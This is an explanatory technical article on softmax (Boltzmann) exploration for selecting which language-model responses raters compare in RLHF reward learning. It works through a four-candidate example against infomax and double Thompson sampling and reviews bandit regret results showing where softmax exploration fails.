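# Softmax (Boltzmann) exploration for choosing which responses to compare in reward learning

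## Why the choice of comparisons matters for a reward model

Softmax selection, or Boltzmann exploration, chooses among options at random but favours those with the highest estimated reward. It comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by acting and observing rewards. *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues, 2017) calls it one of the most standard tools in the field, and cites a 1990 paper by Richard Sutton and the 1998 textbook by Sutton and Andrew Barto for it. In 2024, a team at Google DeepMind tried using it to decide which two answers from a language model a person should compare.

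That job is part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique that turned raw text predictors into assistants such as ChatGPT. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three basic steps. First, engineers train a language model to follow instructions. Next, they collect people's preferences between responses and use them to fit a reward model, which gives each response a numerical score. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses score highly. The reward model replaces human ratings in this last step, so its mistakes pass into the finished assistant.

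*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues at DeepMind, 2024) described passive sampling as the usual way to choose responses for raters at the time. This method draws both responses directly from the language model, without using what the reward model has already learned.

### Fitting scores to comparisons

Comparisons work as training data in large part because people judge answers more easily than they write them. But a rater says only which of two responses is better, while the reward model has to output a number $r(x,y)$ for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$.

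The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects the two. It gives each item a positive strength and sets the chance that one item beats another at its share of their combined strength. If the strength is $e^{r}$, the chance that a rater prefers $y$ to $y'$ is

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{e^{r(x,y)}+e^{r(x,y')}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

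Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of three points gives 0.95.

Training looks for scores that make the raters' actual choices probable. For a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, the cross-entropy loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big),$$

summed over all the comparisons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. Suppose the model scores one response a point above another. If the rater agrees, the loss is 0.31; if the rater picks the other response, it is 1.31. The slope of the loss with respect to the score difference has size one minus the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice, so the agreeing label pushes the scores with a force of 0.27 and the disagreeing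 one with 0.73. A pair whose winner the model already predicts at 95% will usually produce a push of 0.05. Comparisons are not equally instructive, even before anyone asks what they are about.

Only the difference between two scores enters the formula. Adding the same constant to the score of every response to a given prompt therefore changes no predicted preference, as *From Approximation to Emergence* states in a proposition. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, so a score of 4 for a poem and 2 for a piece of tax advice do not imply that the poem is the better answer. In practice, the penalty on large weights that Dwaracherla and colleagues add to the loss will select one set of constants, but the labels provide no evidence for that set over any other. The constants do not affect the choice among responses to the same prompt.

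A more serious limitation is that giving each response a single score forces preferences into one ranking. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) point out in *Contextual Dueling Bandits* that a population's preferences can be cyclic even when each person's are not. If three raters rank three responses as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No assignment of scores reproduces these majorities. Lambert calls the Bradley–Terry form a useful approximation that often works well, which seems about right, and nearly all the work on choosing pairs for reward models assumes it.

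### The collection loop and its price

Comparisons are collected in a loop. For each prompt, the language model generates $N$ candidate responses, a selection rule picks two of them, and a rater says which is better. The new comparison is added to the dataset. The reward model is then updated, usually after a batch of prompts, and its new scores are available for the next selection.

The number of candidates per prompt, $N$, varies a good deal between papers. Dwaracherla and colleagues generated 100 from one small model. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) took one response from each of 30 open-weight models. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) drew 16 in its online runs. Sixteen candidates make 120 possible pairs and 100 make 4,950, but the rater labels only one pair.

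Studies also differ in when they update the models. Asghari and colleagues distinguish three versions. In the offline version, the starting language model supplies every response and training begins after collection ends. The periodic version retrains after every 400 batches, and the online version adjusts both the reward model and the language model after every batch of 64 prompts. Dwaracherla and colleagues updated the reward model throughout but kept the language model that wrote the candidates fixed. A rule that selects responses by score needs a reward model that improves during collection, so a team can't use such a rule if it fits the reward model only at the end.

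Choosing each pair carefully makes sense because the label is the expensive part. Lambert estimates that one human preference label in 2026 costs about $1 or more, sometimes over $10, while a label from an AI model costs less than a cent. His example of a smaller contract with a data vendor is about $500,000, which buys roughly 50,000 to 500,000 human labels at $1 to $10 each. Each label carries at most one bit of information. Labels also become less useful over time, because preference data works best when the responses come from the current family of models, and next year's model will write differently.

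Cheap AI labels weaken this argument but do not remove it. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias and that AI data is the reverse, with systematic errors that can carry over into the trained model. He does not expect AI feedback to fully replace human data. Melikidze and colleagues see the bottleneck in low-resource and expert domains, where competent raters are hardest to find. However, these teams tested their selection rules without human raters. Dwaracherla and colleagues, and later Asghari and colleagues, simulated raters with a larger reward model built from human preferences, and Melikidze and colleagues used a large language model as judge.

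A poor choice of pairs wastes money and can also teach a reward model the wrong preferences. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that if every rejected response in a dataset is obviously bad, the data may teach a preference for a certain format, or for refusing certain requests, and nothing about subtle truthfulness. Collecting more labels of the same kind would not fix this.

### Bandits, duels and regret

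The standard mathematical model of this kind of choice is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine. A learner has $K$ arms to choose from, and each arm $i$ gives random rewards with an unknown mean $\mu_i$. In each round, the learner pulls one arm and sees only that arm's reward. Exploitation means pulling the arm with the best record so far, while exploration means pulling another because the records may be misleading. A learner that only exploits can abandon the best arm after a few unlucky pulls and never discover that it was the best.

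Regret measures the cost of the arms that the learner should not have pulled. Write $\Delta_i$ for the gap between the best mean and the mean of arm $i$, and $N_{T,i}$ for the number of times the learner pulls arm $i$ in $T$ rounds. As Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues define it, regret is then

$$R_T = \sum_i \Delta_i\, \mathbb{E}[N_{T,i}].$$

With two arms of mean reward 0.6 and 0.5, a learner that pulls the worse arm 200 times in 1,000 rounds has a regret of 20. If it keeps pulling that arm a fifth of the time, its regret grows linearly and reaches 2,000 after 100,000 rounds. With good algorithms, regret grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds $T$, so going from 1,000 to 100,000 rounds raises it by only two thirds.

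In a dueling bandit, which Yue and colleagues introduced in 2009, the learner pulls two arms and sees only which one wins. The motivation came from web search, where a user's choice between two rankings is more reliable than a rating of either. Dudík and colleagues added context, which is information that arrives before each duel and changes which arm is best. Preference collection closely fits this contextual dueling bandit, with the prompt as the context, the candidate responses as the arms, and the rater's choice as the feedback.

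With two arms on show, regret needs a new definition. *Neural Dueling Bandits* (2024) gives the two common ones, where $f$ is the true score and $y^\star$ the best response available:

$$r^{\text{avg}} = f(y^\star) - \frac{f(y)+f(y')}{2}, \qquad r^{\text{weak}} = f(y^\star) - \max\{f(y), f(y')\}.$$

If a learner shows the best response, with a true score of 2, beside one that scores 0, the average regret is 1 and the weak regret is 0. Average regret reaches zero only when both responses are as good as the best. A learner could achieve this by showing the best response beside itself, but a rater's choice between identical texts carries no information. Dwaracherla and colleagues avoid this by requiring the two responses to differ.

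The analogy is loose in one respect. Bandit algorithms typically keep a tally for each arm, but each of the 202,000 prompts that Asghari and colleagues used is unique, so almost no arm is pulled twice. The reward model therefore has to estimate the reward of a new response by generalising from other responses.

### Three aims that come apart

A team that collects comparisons might want low regret during collection, an accurate reward model at the end, or a good final policy (how the language model responds after training). People talk about "efficient exploration" without distinguishing these goals.

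Regret during collection matters when the people comparing responses also need the answers. Some applications gather preferences from their users in everyday use, where a bad response leaves the user without a good answer. A paid rater loses nothing by reading one. Dudík and colleagues formally distinguish two scenarios: in "explore-then-exploit" only the final policy counts, while in "full-explore-exploit" every duel counts.

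Two equally accurate reward models can lead to policies of different quality. Take four responses with true scores of 3, 2.5, −1 and −2. Suppose one reward model orders them correctly except that it swaps the top two, and another swaps only the bottom two. Both are equally accurate in that they predict the winner in five of the six possible pairs. A policy that returns the response its reward model scores highest loses half a point of true score with the first model and nothing with the second.

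Infomax picks the pair whose predicted preference probability is most uncertain. Dwaracherla and colleagues object that it can use labels to refine the score of a response that earlier labels have already shown to be poor. This is reasonable for a team that wants accurate scores everywhere, but mostly wasteful for one that wants the best response.

Melikidze and colleagues test each collected dataset twice, once by training a reward model on it and once by fine-tuning a language model on it, mainly with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. They report that one existing method, which always pairs a response from a large model with one from a small model of the same family, performs well only for DPO fine-tuning. A claim that one selection rule is better is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which test it is based on.

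### Missing data and disagreeing raters

Two quite different situations might lead a reward model to give a 50% chance that raters will prefer one response to another.

The model may be uncertain because it lacks data. If its training comparisons all concern everyday chat and the prompt asks for a clause in a shipping contract, many ways of scoring two drafts of the clause fit the existing labels equally well, some favouring one draft and some the other. This is epistemic uncertainty, and more labels on contract drafting would reduce it.

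Or the raters may really be split. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that preference labels are judgments people make under instructions, time pressure and the influence of their own culture. Two reasonable annotators may disagree about how to answer a question about sleep, with one preferring a brisk answer and the other a warm one. This is label noise, and collecting more data does not remove it.

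Label noise can be large. In the simulator of Dwaracherla and colleagues, two labels for the same query agree only about 62% of the time on average, compared with 50% for coin flips. They attribute most of the disagreement to differences among raters, because they expect that one person would rarely contradict themselves on the same question. For a single query, 62% agreement means that raters split roughly three to one. With 100 labels on that query, one could estimate the split to within about four percentage points, and with 10,000 to within less than half a point. About one rater in four would still pick the less popular response, even with almost no epistemic uncertainty left.

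This distinction affects which pair to label next. On an evenly split pair that the model already scores correctly, each new label pushes the scores with a force of 0.5, which is larger than the push from most informative pairs late in training, but on average these pushes cancel. The contract drafts also get a 50% prediction, but they are worth labeling. An epistemic neural network, often an ensemble that produces many plausible reward functions, can distinguish the two cases because its members' predictions differ for the contract drafts and agree for the evenly split pair. Softmax selection can't distinguish them because it uses only a point estimate, a single predicted score with no measure of its reliability, which gives 50% in both cases.

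## How softmax selection picks a pair: one prompt worked through

Softmax selection has two settings that an engineer chooses: the number of candidates $N$ and the temperature $\tau$. For each prompt $x$, the version that Dwaracherla and colleagues used runs as follows:

1. The language model generates $N$ candidates, $y_1, \dots, y_N$.
2. The reward model gives each candidate a score, $r_n = r(x, y_n)$.
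3. The program converts the scores into probabilities $q_n$ with the formula below.
4. It draws one candidate with these probabilities, sets it aside, rescales the other probabilities so that they add up to one again, and draws the second.

$$q_n = \frac{e^{r_n/\tau}}{\sum_{m=1}^{N} e^{r_m/\tau}}$$

The ratio of two of these probabilities is $q_i/q_j = e^{(r_i-r_j)/\tau}$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, $e^{r_i-r_j}$ is the predicted odds that a rater prefers $i$ to $j$, so at a temperature of 1 the ratio equals those odds. At a temperature of 0.5 it equals their square, and at a temperature of 2 it equals their square root.

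The chance of drawing $i$ first and $j$ second is $q_i$ times $q_j/(1-q_i)$, the rescaled probability of $j$ once $i$ is out of the way. Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019), in *Stochastic Beams and Where to Find Them*, give the general formula for drawing any number of items like this. Only the pair matters here, so the two orders add up:

$$P(\{i,j\}) = q_i\,q_j\left(\frac{1}{1-q_i}+\frac{1}{1-q_j}\right).$$

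At a very high temperature, every exponent is close to zero and every $q_n$ is close to $1/N$. Picking two responses at random from $N$ random responses is the same as drawing two directly from the language model, which is passive sampling. At a very low temperature, the top-scoring candidate has nearly all the probability, and once the program sets it aside, the runner-up has nearly all of what remains, so the rater almost always sees the top two.

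Each draw can also have its own temperature. Dwaracherla and colleagues tried a version they call Greedy-Boltzmann, which fixes the first temperature at zero, so the top-scoring candidate always appears and softmax selection only picks its opponent. If the second temperature is very high, the opponent is a random candidate. They found no benefit from separate temperatures.

Language models have a separate sampling temperature, used in the same formula to choose each next word or word fragment. It affects how varied the $N$ candidates are. The temperature $\tau$ is used only after the candidates have been generated.

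### Four candidates

In this invented example, a language model has written four answers to one prompt. A, B and D are prose, like most responses in the training data, while C is a table, a format that raters have rarely judged. The standard error measures the epistemic uncertainty in each score, and the true value should lie within one standard error of the estimate about two times in three. The temperature is 0.5.

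| Candidate | Score | Standard error | $e^{\text{score}/0.5}$ | Probability $q$ | Share of pairs that include it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.1 | 54.6 | 0.55 | 92% |
| B | 1.8 | 0.1 | 36.6 | 0.37 | 85% |
| C | 1.0 | 1.5 | 7.4 | 0.07 | 21% |
| D | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.01 | 3% |

The pair formula selects A and B 76.5% of the time, A and C 13.4%, B and C 7.3%, A and D 1.8%, B and D 1.0%, and C and D 0.2%. The last column sums the probabilities of the pairs that include each candidate. C appears in 21% of pairs although its $q$ is only 7%, because there are two draws and A is usually removed after the first. Kool and colleagues point out that an item's chance of being in the sample is not proportional to its $q$.

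The temperature makes a big difference to the result:

| Temperature | A and B together | C in the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.97% | 0.03% |
| 0.25 | 95% | 4.5% |
| 0.5 | 76.5% | 21% |
| 1 | 50% | 37% |
| 2 | 33% | 45% |
| Very high | 17% | 50% |

With the greedy variant at the same temperature of 0.5, A appears every time and C is its opponent in 16% of pairs.

If raters had judged hundreds of tables and C's standard error were 0.1 instead of 1.5, softmax selection would still show C in 21% of pairs, because the formula for $q$ does not include the standard error.

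If C's score is reliable, a fifth of the labels looks like too many for C, which is almost certainly a full point worse than A. If the score is unreliable, a fifth looks like too few, because C may well be the best of the four. Softmax doesn't distinguish between C's low score, which comes mostly from a lack of evidence, and D's, which comes from evidence. Sukhija, Coros and colleagues (2024), in *MAXINFORL*, a paper on exploration in robot-like control tasks, call such exploration "undirected" because it ignores what the learner doesn't know.

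The problem is easier to see if we draw the pair another way. Kool and colleagues describe a trick that replaces the successive draws with a single round of random noise. Each candidate gets an independent random number $G_n$ from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, and we keep the two candidates with the highest values of $r_n + \tau G_n$. The pair probabilities are exactly those given above.

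Gumbel noise has a standard deviation of about 1.28, so at a temperature of 0.5 each score gets noise with a standard deviation of 0.64. Softmax selection therefore explores roughly as if every score had a standard error of 0.64. That is six times too large for A, B and D and less than half the right size for C, so no single temperature can fit all four.

A response with a mistakenly low score can keep that score because softmax selection rarely picks it, so it gets few labels. In a bandit with separate arms, softmax exploration can even settle permanently on a worse arm. A reward model is less vulnerable because labels on tables written for other prompts can also correct C's score. However, if the model scores those tables low for the same reason, softmax selection will undersample them too.

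### Infomax and double Thompson sampling on the same numbers

Infomax and double Thompson sampling both use the plausible reward functions of an epistemic neural network. To work through them by hand, suppose that each candidate's plausible scores are normally distributed, with the mean and standard error in the table, and independent of the other candidates' scores. Independence is a simplification, because reward functions fitted to the same comparisons usually have related errors.

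Infomax starts by drawing $M$ plausible reward functions. For every pair, it computes the Bradley–Terry preference probability under each function, and then the variance of these $M$ probabilities. It selects the pair with the largest variance. (The pseudocode of Dwaracherla and colleagues prints the probability as $R/(R+R')$, which works only if $R$ stands for the exponential of the score.)

Take B against C. A reward function that puts C one standard error above its estimate, at 2.5, gives B a 33% chance of winning. One that puts C one standard error below, at −0.5, gives B 91%. For A against B, moving both scores by a standard error in opposite directions only shifts A's chance between 50% and 60%. With a very large number of draws, the standard deviations of the preference probability are:

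| Pair | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
| B and C | 0.257 |
| A and C | 0.249 |
| C and D | 0.249 |
| A and B | 0.035 |
| B and D | 0.017 |
| A and D | 0.015 |

Infomax therefore picks B and C. All three pairs that include C rank far above the rest, and B is a slightly better match for C than the others because the logistic curve is steepest when two scores are close. With the 30 draws that Dwaracherla and colleagues used, sampling noise would often put C and D first instead. That pair would be nearly as good by infomax's criterion, although D has no realistic chance of being the best response.

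Double Thompson sampling, which Dwaracherla and colleagues take from a 2016 paper by Wu and Liu, instead draws one plausible reward function and selects the response that this function ranks first. It then draws another function and selects that one's top response. If the two responses are the same, it redraws the second function, up to 30 times in their experiments. If they still match, it picks the second response at random.

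The pair this method picks depends on how often each candidate comes first. C comes first in about 25% of draws, when its plausible score exceeds roughly 2.0, two thirds of a standard error above its estimate. A comes first in about 69% of draws, B in 6%, and D practically never. Redrawing until the responses differ is equivalent to setting the first one aside, so the pair formula for softmax selection applies again with these probabilities in place of $q$. It gives A and C 79% of the time, A and B 17%, and B and C 3.5%. C is in about 83% of pairs.

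A real ensemble is coarser than a normal distribution. If it has ten members, there is about a 5% chance that none of them ranks C first, in which case C appears only if the method falls back on a random opponent.

C is worth this much attention because its score is the only uncertainty that matters much for finding the best response in this example. A team that learned C's true score exactly could switch from A to C if C turned out to be better, which would improve its chosen response by 0.23 points on average. Learning the exact difference between A and B would improve it by only 0.005 points, because B is probably worse than A and the possible gain is small if it isn't.

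When C's standard error is reduced to 0.1, infomax switches to A and B, the closest pair, because all four scores are now equally certain. Double Thompson sampling changes too, and shows A and B about 95% of the time. The other 5% comes from the random fallback. A now ranks first in 92% of draws, so sometimes 30 redraws in a row all return A.

### Why a near-tie can waste a label

At a temperature of 0.1, softmax selection picks A and B for about 9,997 of every 10,000 pairs. The reward model predicts a 55% to 45% preference between them, so if it is right, 45 out of 100 raters will pick the lower-scoring response. Since prompts rarely repeat, the training data will seldom contain this exact pair again, but it will contain many similar pairs of good, conventional answers that raters find hard to separate.

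There is a respectable argument in favour of near-ties. Fisher information is the standard statistical measure of how much an observation contributes to the estimate of an unknown quantity. Let $d$ be the score difference between two responses and $p=\sigma(d)$ the chance that the first wins. As in the training loss, a label pushes $d$ up with a force of $1-p$ if the first response wins and down with a force of $p$ if it loses. Fisher information is the average of the squared force:

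$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p).$$

The Fisher information from a comparison is highest, at 0.25, when both responses are equally likely to be preferred. It falls to 0.10 when one response leads by two points and to 0.05 when it leads by three. Of the six pairs in the example, A and B have the highest value, 0.248, compared with 0.214 for B and C. A rule based only on Fisher information would therefore choose A and B, the pair that low-temperature softmax selection also favors.

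But a label's contribution adds to information that the model already has. Write $v$ for the variance of the estimated difference, so that $1/v$ measures its precision. To a good approximation, one label changes it to

$$\frac{1}{v_{\text{new}}} = \frac{1}{v} + p(1-p).$$

*Active preference learning for ordering items in- and out-of-sample* (Bergström, Dubhashi and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of this update for many parameters at once. For A and B, the variance $v$ is $0.1^2+0.1^2=0.02$ and the precision is 50. One label raises the precision to 50.25, which reduces the variance by half a percent, so halving the variance would take about 200 labels. For B and C, $v$ is 2.26 and the precision is only 0.44. One label raises the precision to 0.66 and reduces the variance by about a third. The approximation is rough when the uncertainty is this large, but a label clearly reduces the variance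 by a much larger fraction for B and C than for A and B.

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, apply the same theory to reward models. Their formula multiplies $p(1-p)$ by a term for how much the two responses differ in the features the reward model uses. Raters may split evenly between two paraphrases of one answer, but the paraphrases have almost the same features, so the label provides almost no information about other responses. The paper compares eight ways of choosing comparisons and finds that two based on Fisher information performed strongly and consistently. One of these adds the information from past labels to that of the new batch, as the example requires.

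In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011), Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues separate noise from missing knowledge in another way. They take the entropy of the model's overall prediction, which is one bit for a 50% prediction and zero for a certain one, and subtract the average entropy of the individual plausible models' predictions. That average is the unpredictability that would remain even if one knew which model was right. The difference is the expected information gain from the label.

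For A and B, the overall prediction has an entropy of 0.993 bits, and the average entropy over plausible reward functions is 0.989 bits, so the expected gain is 0.004 bits. For B and C, the entropies are 0.944 and 0.719 bits, so the expected gain is about 0.23 bits, roughly sixty times as much. A rule that used only the entropy of the overall prediction would choose A and B. Houlsby and colleagues describe rules of this type repeatedly querying noisy points near a decision boundary. In their tests, one such rule performed poorly on an artificial dataset with a block of noisy points near the boundary.

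With this measure, one can compare all the selection rules on the four candidates:

| Selection rule | Share of pairs with C | Expected information per label (bits) | Average estimated score of the responses shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive sampling | 50% | 0.11 | 1.2 |
| Softmax, temperature 0.5 | 21% | 0.05 | 1.8 |
| Greedy plus softmax, temperature 0.5 | 16% | 0.04 | 1.8 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 83% | 0.18 | 1.6 |
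| Infomax | 100% | 0.23 | 1.4 |

In this example, softmax selection gets less than half as much information per label as passive sampling, even though it uses the reward model. The result depends on the invented numbers, which give the largest uncertainty to a response with a mediocre score. If that response had the highest score, softmax selection would show it nearly every time. The rule works well when the uncertain responses also happen to have high scores.

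Whether comparing a near-tie is a waste also depends on the aim. Bergström and colleagues wanted to order a whole set of items correctly, where swapping two neighbours counts as much as swapping any other pair. In a test of ordering 200 chest X-rays by apparent age, they compared their method with that of Houlsby and colleagues over 2,000 simulated comparisons. Houlsby's method improved about as fast at first but then levelled off, most likely because it avoided pairs on which raters disagree. Such pairs need more labels than others to order correctly.

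One of the two versions of Bergström and colleagues' method uses the infomax criterion, which selects the pair with the largest variance in predicted preference. Infomax is thus a reasonable choice for ranking all the candidates. But if the estimates are right, a team that only wants a good response to return loses at most 0.2 points by confusing A and B, so it has little reason to pay for 200 labels to tell them apart.

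### A temperature that drifts during training

The labels determine the scores only up to an additive constant. That constant doesn't affect $q$, because adding it to every score multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels.

Multiplying all the scores by a constant does change the selection probabilities. Doubling the scores has the same effect as halving the temperature, so in the example the effective temperature falls to 0.25 even though the engineer has not changed $\tau$. The ranking stays the same, but C's share of pairs falls from 21% to 4.5% and the share of A and B together rises from 76.5% to 95%.

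The scale of a reward model's scores changes during training. If the scores early in training were a tenth of their later size, C would be in 48% of pairs, and softmax selection would be hard to distinguish from passive sampling. As the model learns to separate responses, the scores spread out and selection with the same $\tau$ becomes greedier.

The Bradley–Terry loss favors larger score gaps because it is close to zero when a prediction is both correct and confident. *ENCORE* (2025), a paper on combining safety scores, uses this fact in a proof. The loss is 0.31 when the preferred response leads by one point, 0.13 when it leads by two, and 0.02 when it leads by four. If each pair has only one label and the network is flexible enough to fit nearly all the labels, it can keep reducing the loss by scaling up every score.

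Contradictory labels limit the stretching. If raters split three to one on pairs that look alike to the model, the loss is lowest at a lead of $\log 3$, or about 1.1 points, and rises beyond that. A penalty on large weights also limits the stretching, but Dwaracherla and colleagues divide theirs by the number of labels collected, so it weakens as the dataset grows.

Softmax selection becomes greedier as evidence accumulates, but the speed depends on things like the learning rate and the weight penalty, and it is the same for responses whose scores are well estimated and those whose scores aren't. The effect of a given temperature also varies between prompts. If the candidates for one prompt have scores within 0.1 of each other and those for another are spread over five points, the same temperature gives almost random pairs for the first and almost always the top two for the second.

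This also makes temperatures hard to compare between studies, since 0.1 has a different effect with each reward model. Dwaracherla and colleagues tried values from 0.0001 to 1,000, which is sensible when the scale isn't known in advance. Double Thompson sampling avoids this problem because doubling every score in every plausible reward function does not change which response each function ranks first.

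Dividing each prompt's scores by their standard deviation before applying the softmax formula would make the effective temperature the same for every prompt, but it would also magnify meaningless differences among candidates that are about equally good.

### Why teams use it anyway

Sukhija and colleagues attribute the continued popularity of basic exploration methods, including softmax, to their simplicity and scalability. Here, softmax selection uses an ordinary reward model, which the team needs anyway. The team has to tune one parameter besides the number of candidates. An ensemble requires more decisions, such as how many models to train and how to keep them from all converging on the same answer.

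With 100 candidates, softmax selection takes only 100 exponentials and two random draws per prompt. Infomax with 100 candidates and 30 reward functions computes 148,500 preference probabilities per prompt, but both amounts of computation are trivial next to running a language model. The main difference in compute comes from the reward model. That difference was small in the setup of Dwaracherla and colleagues, because each ensemble member was a small network on top of a shared language model with fixed weights. A team that trains all the weights of a large reward model would need about ten times as much compute for ten separate copies. Softmax selection doesn't reduce the compute needed to generate the candidates.

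Softmax selection also does not rely on accurate uncertainty estimates. Suppose every member of an ensemble makes the same mistake about tables and they agree closely on C's score, so that its apparent standard error is 0.1 when it should be 1.5. Infomax would then choose A and B, and double Thompson sampling would show C in under 3% of pairs, only through its random fallback. Softmax selection would still show C in 21% of pairs.

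Every candidate has some chance of being picked, since an exponential is never zero, but at low temperatures that chance can be negligible. At a temperature of 0.1, D would appear in about one pair in 65 million.

Softmax selection also shows responses that the model currently estimates to be better, with an average score of 1.8 in the example against 1.2 for passive sampling. This matters if the raters are users who want an answer. It also means that raters label the kind of response the final policy is likely to produce.

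Other rules that use only a point estimate also miss some comparisons. Shen and colleagues describe one that picks the pair with a predicted preference closest to 50%, and another that picks the pair with the largest difference in scores. On the four candidates, the first always chooses A and B and the second always chooses A and D, so raters would never see C under either rule. Dwaracherla and colleagues tried many alternatives with the same inputs and found none better than softmax selection, which suggests to them that it does about as well as a point estimate allows.

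## A two-armed bandit in which softmax exploration fails

Softmax selection gives few labels to a response with a mistakenly low score, so the mistake can last. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues worked out how much damage this can do in a bandit with separate arms. They studied the usual form of softmax exploration, which draws arm $i$ in round $t$ with probability

$$p_{t,i} \propto e^{\eta_t \hat{\mu}_{t,i}}.$$

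Here $\hat{\mu}_{t,i}$ is the average reward from arm $i$ so far, and $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, the inverse of the temperature. The learning rate normally rises on a schedule, so that the learner explores at first and exploits later.

The benchmark comes from a 1985 paper by Lai and Robbins. If the means of two arms differ by a gap $\Delta$, even a good general-purpose algorithm has regret of at least the order of $\log T/\Delta$, and several algorithms achieve this rate. Softmax exploration has trouble matching it. If the learning rate rises slowly, the learner keeps drawing the worse arm, and if it rises quickly, the learner may abandon the better arm permanently.

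### Too much exploration, even with known means

Proposition 1 of the paper assumes that the learner knows both means exactly. Softmax exploration still draws the worse arm with probability

$$P(\text{worse arm}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\eta_t \Delta}}.$$

This probability has to fall about as fast as $1/t$ for the number of such draws to grow only like $\log T$, because the sum $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/T$ is roughly $\log T$. A learning rate of $\log(t\Delta^2)/\Delta$ achieves this, since it makes the exponential equal to $t\Delta^2$. By the proposition, regret grows faster than $\log T/\Delta$ if the learning rate grows more slowly than this.

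With a gap of 0.1, the required rate at round 10,000 is $\log(100)/0.1$, or about 46, which corresponds to a temperature of 0.02. A schedule of $2\log t$ has reached only 18 by then. The formula above gives the following figures for a gap of 0.1:

| Schedule | Learning rate at round 10,000 | Chance of the worse arm at that round | Draws of the worse arm in a million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 1 | 1 | 47.5% | 475,000 |
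| $2\log t$ | 18 | 13.7% | 73,000 |
| $4\log t$ | 37 | 2.5% | 6,600 |
| $\log(t\Delta^2)/\Delta$, from 0 upwards | 46 | 1.0% | 900 |

All of these draws are unnecessary, because the learner already knows which arm is better.

"More slowly" here means that the ratio of the learning rate to the required rate shrinks to zero. The proposition therefore doesn't cover a schedule that always runs at half the required rate. That schedule also does badly, though, because its regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$ by the same formula.

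### Committing too early

Theorem 1 shows that raising the learning rate faster can fail when the learner has to estimate the means.

In the theorem's example, one arm always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 1 with probability $1/2+\Delta$ and 0 otherwise, so it is the better arm. The learner starts by pulling each arm once. If $\Delta = 0.1$, the better arm has a 40% chance of giving 0 on this first pull. Its average reward is then 0, while the other arm's is 1/2.

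The rival's average will stay at 1/2 forever, and the better arm's average can change only if the learner pulls that arm again. In round $t$ this happens with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\eta_t/2}} \le e^{-\eta_t/2}.$$

If $\eta_t = c\log t$, the bound on the right is $t^{-c/2}$. When $c$ is greater than 2, these chances have a finite sum over all future rounds. The proof picks a round $t_0$ late enough that the chances after it add up to at most one half. The learner has pulled the better arm at most $t_0$ times by then, so there is a probability of at least $(1/2-\Delta)^{t_0}$ that it has paid only zeros. In that case, the learner has at least an even chance of never pulling it again, and it loses $\Delta$ on average in every remaining round:

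$$R_T \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\,(T-t_0)\left(\tfrac{1}{2}-\Delta\right)^{t_0}.$$

The factor that multiplies $T$ may be tiny, but it doesn't depend on $T$, so regret is linear. (The paper's last integral multiplies by $c/2-1$ where it should divide, which changes the value of $t_0$ but not the result.)

The probability of getting stuck can be large. With a schedule of $4\log t$, the chance of returning to the better arm in round $t$ is $1/(1+t^2)$. After a first payment of 0, which has a 40% chance, the learner has a 68% chance of never pulling the better arm again, so it gets stuck this way in 27% of runs. With a gap of 0.1, those runs alone contribute an average regret of about 27,000 over a million rounds. By the standard of Proposition 1, the same schedule is also too slow for this gap, so the learner explores too much when its estimates are right.

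At exactly $2\log t$, the chance of returning in round $t$ is $1/(1+t)$, and these chances sum to infinity. The probability that the learner stays away from round 3 through round $T$ is $3/(T+1)$, which goes to zero as $T$ grows, so the learner eventually returns.

The underlying problem is that the learner pulls an overestimated arm often and soon discovers the error, but stops collecting the evidence that would correct an underestimate. Greedy choice, the limit of softmax exploration at zero temperature, has the same weakness. Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023), in *Bandit Social Learning*, claim the first general results on how greedy choice fails in bandits. According to *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026), such failures still have a substantial probability even if the learner starts with many samples.

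### A schedule that needs the gap and the horizon

Theorem 2 gives a schedule that avoids both problems. For $K$ arms with rewards between 0 and 1, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the best arm and the runner-up, it is

$$\eta_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } t < \tau,\\ \log(t\Delta^2)/\Delta & \text{if } t \ge \tau,\end{cases} \qquad \tau = \frac{16eK\log T}{\Delta^2}.$$

During the warm-up, before round $\tau$, the learning rate is so low that softmax exploration chooses arms almost uniformly at random. Each arm has a probability of at least $1/(eK)$ in every round, regardless of past rewards, so the learner keeps sampling an arm even after an unlucky start. By the end of the warm-up, it has very probably estimated each mean to within a quarter of the gap. It then switches to the rate that Proposition 1 requires. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues call the schedule "admittedly artificial" and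 compare it to exploring for a fixed period and then committing to the best arm.

The theorem bounds regret by

$$R_T \le \frac{16eK\log T}{\Delta^2} + \frac{9K}{\Delta^2},$$

which is of order $K\log T/\Delta^2$. One step of the proof seems to need twice the stated learning rate after the warm-up, but doubling it does not change the order of the bound.

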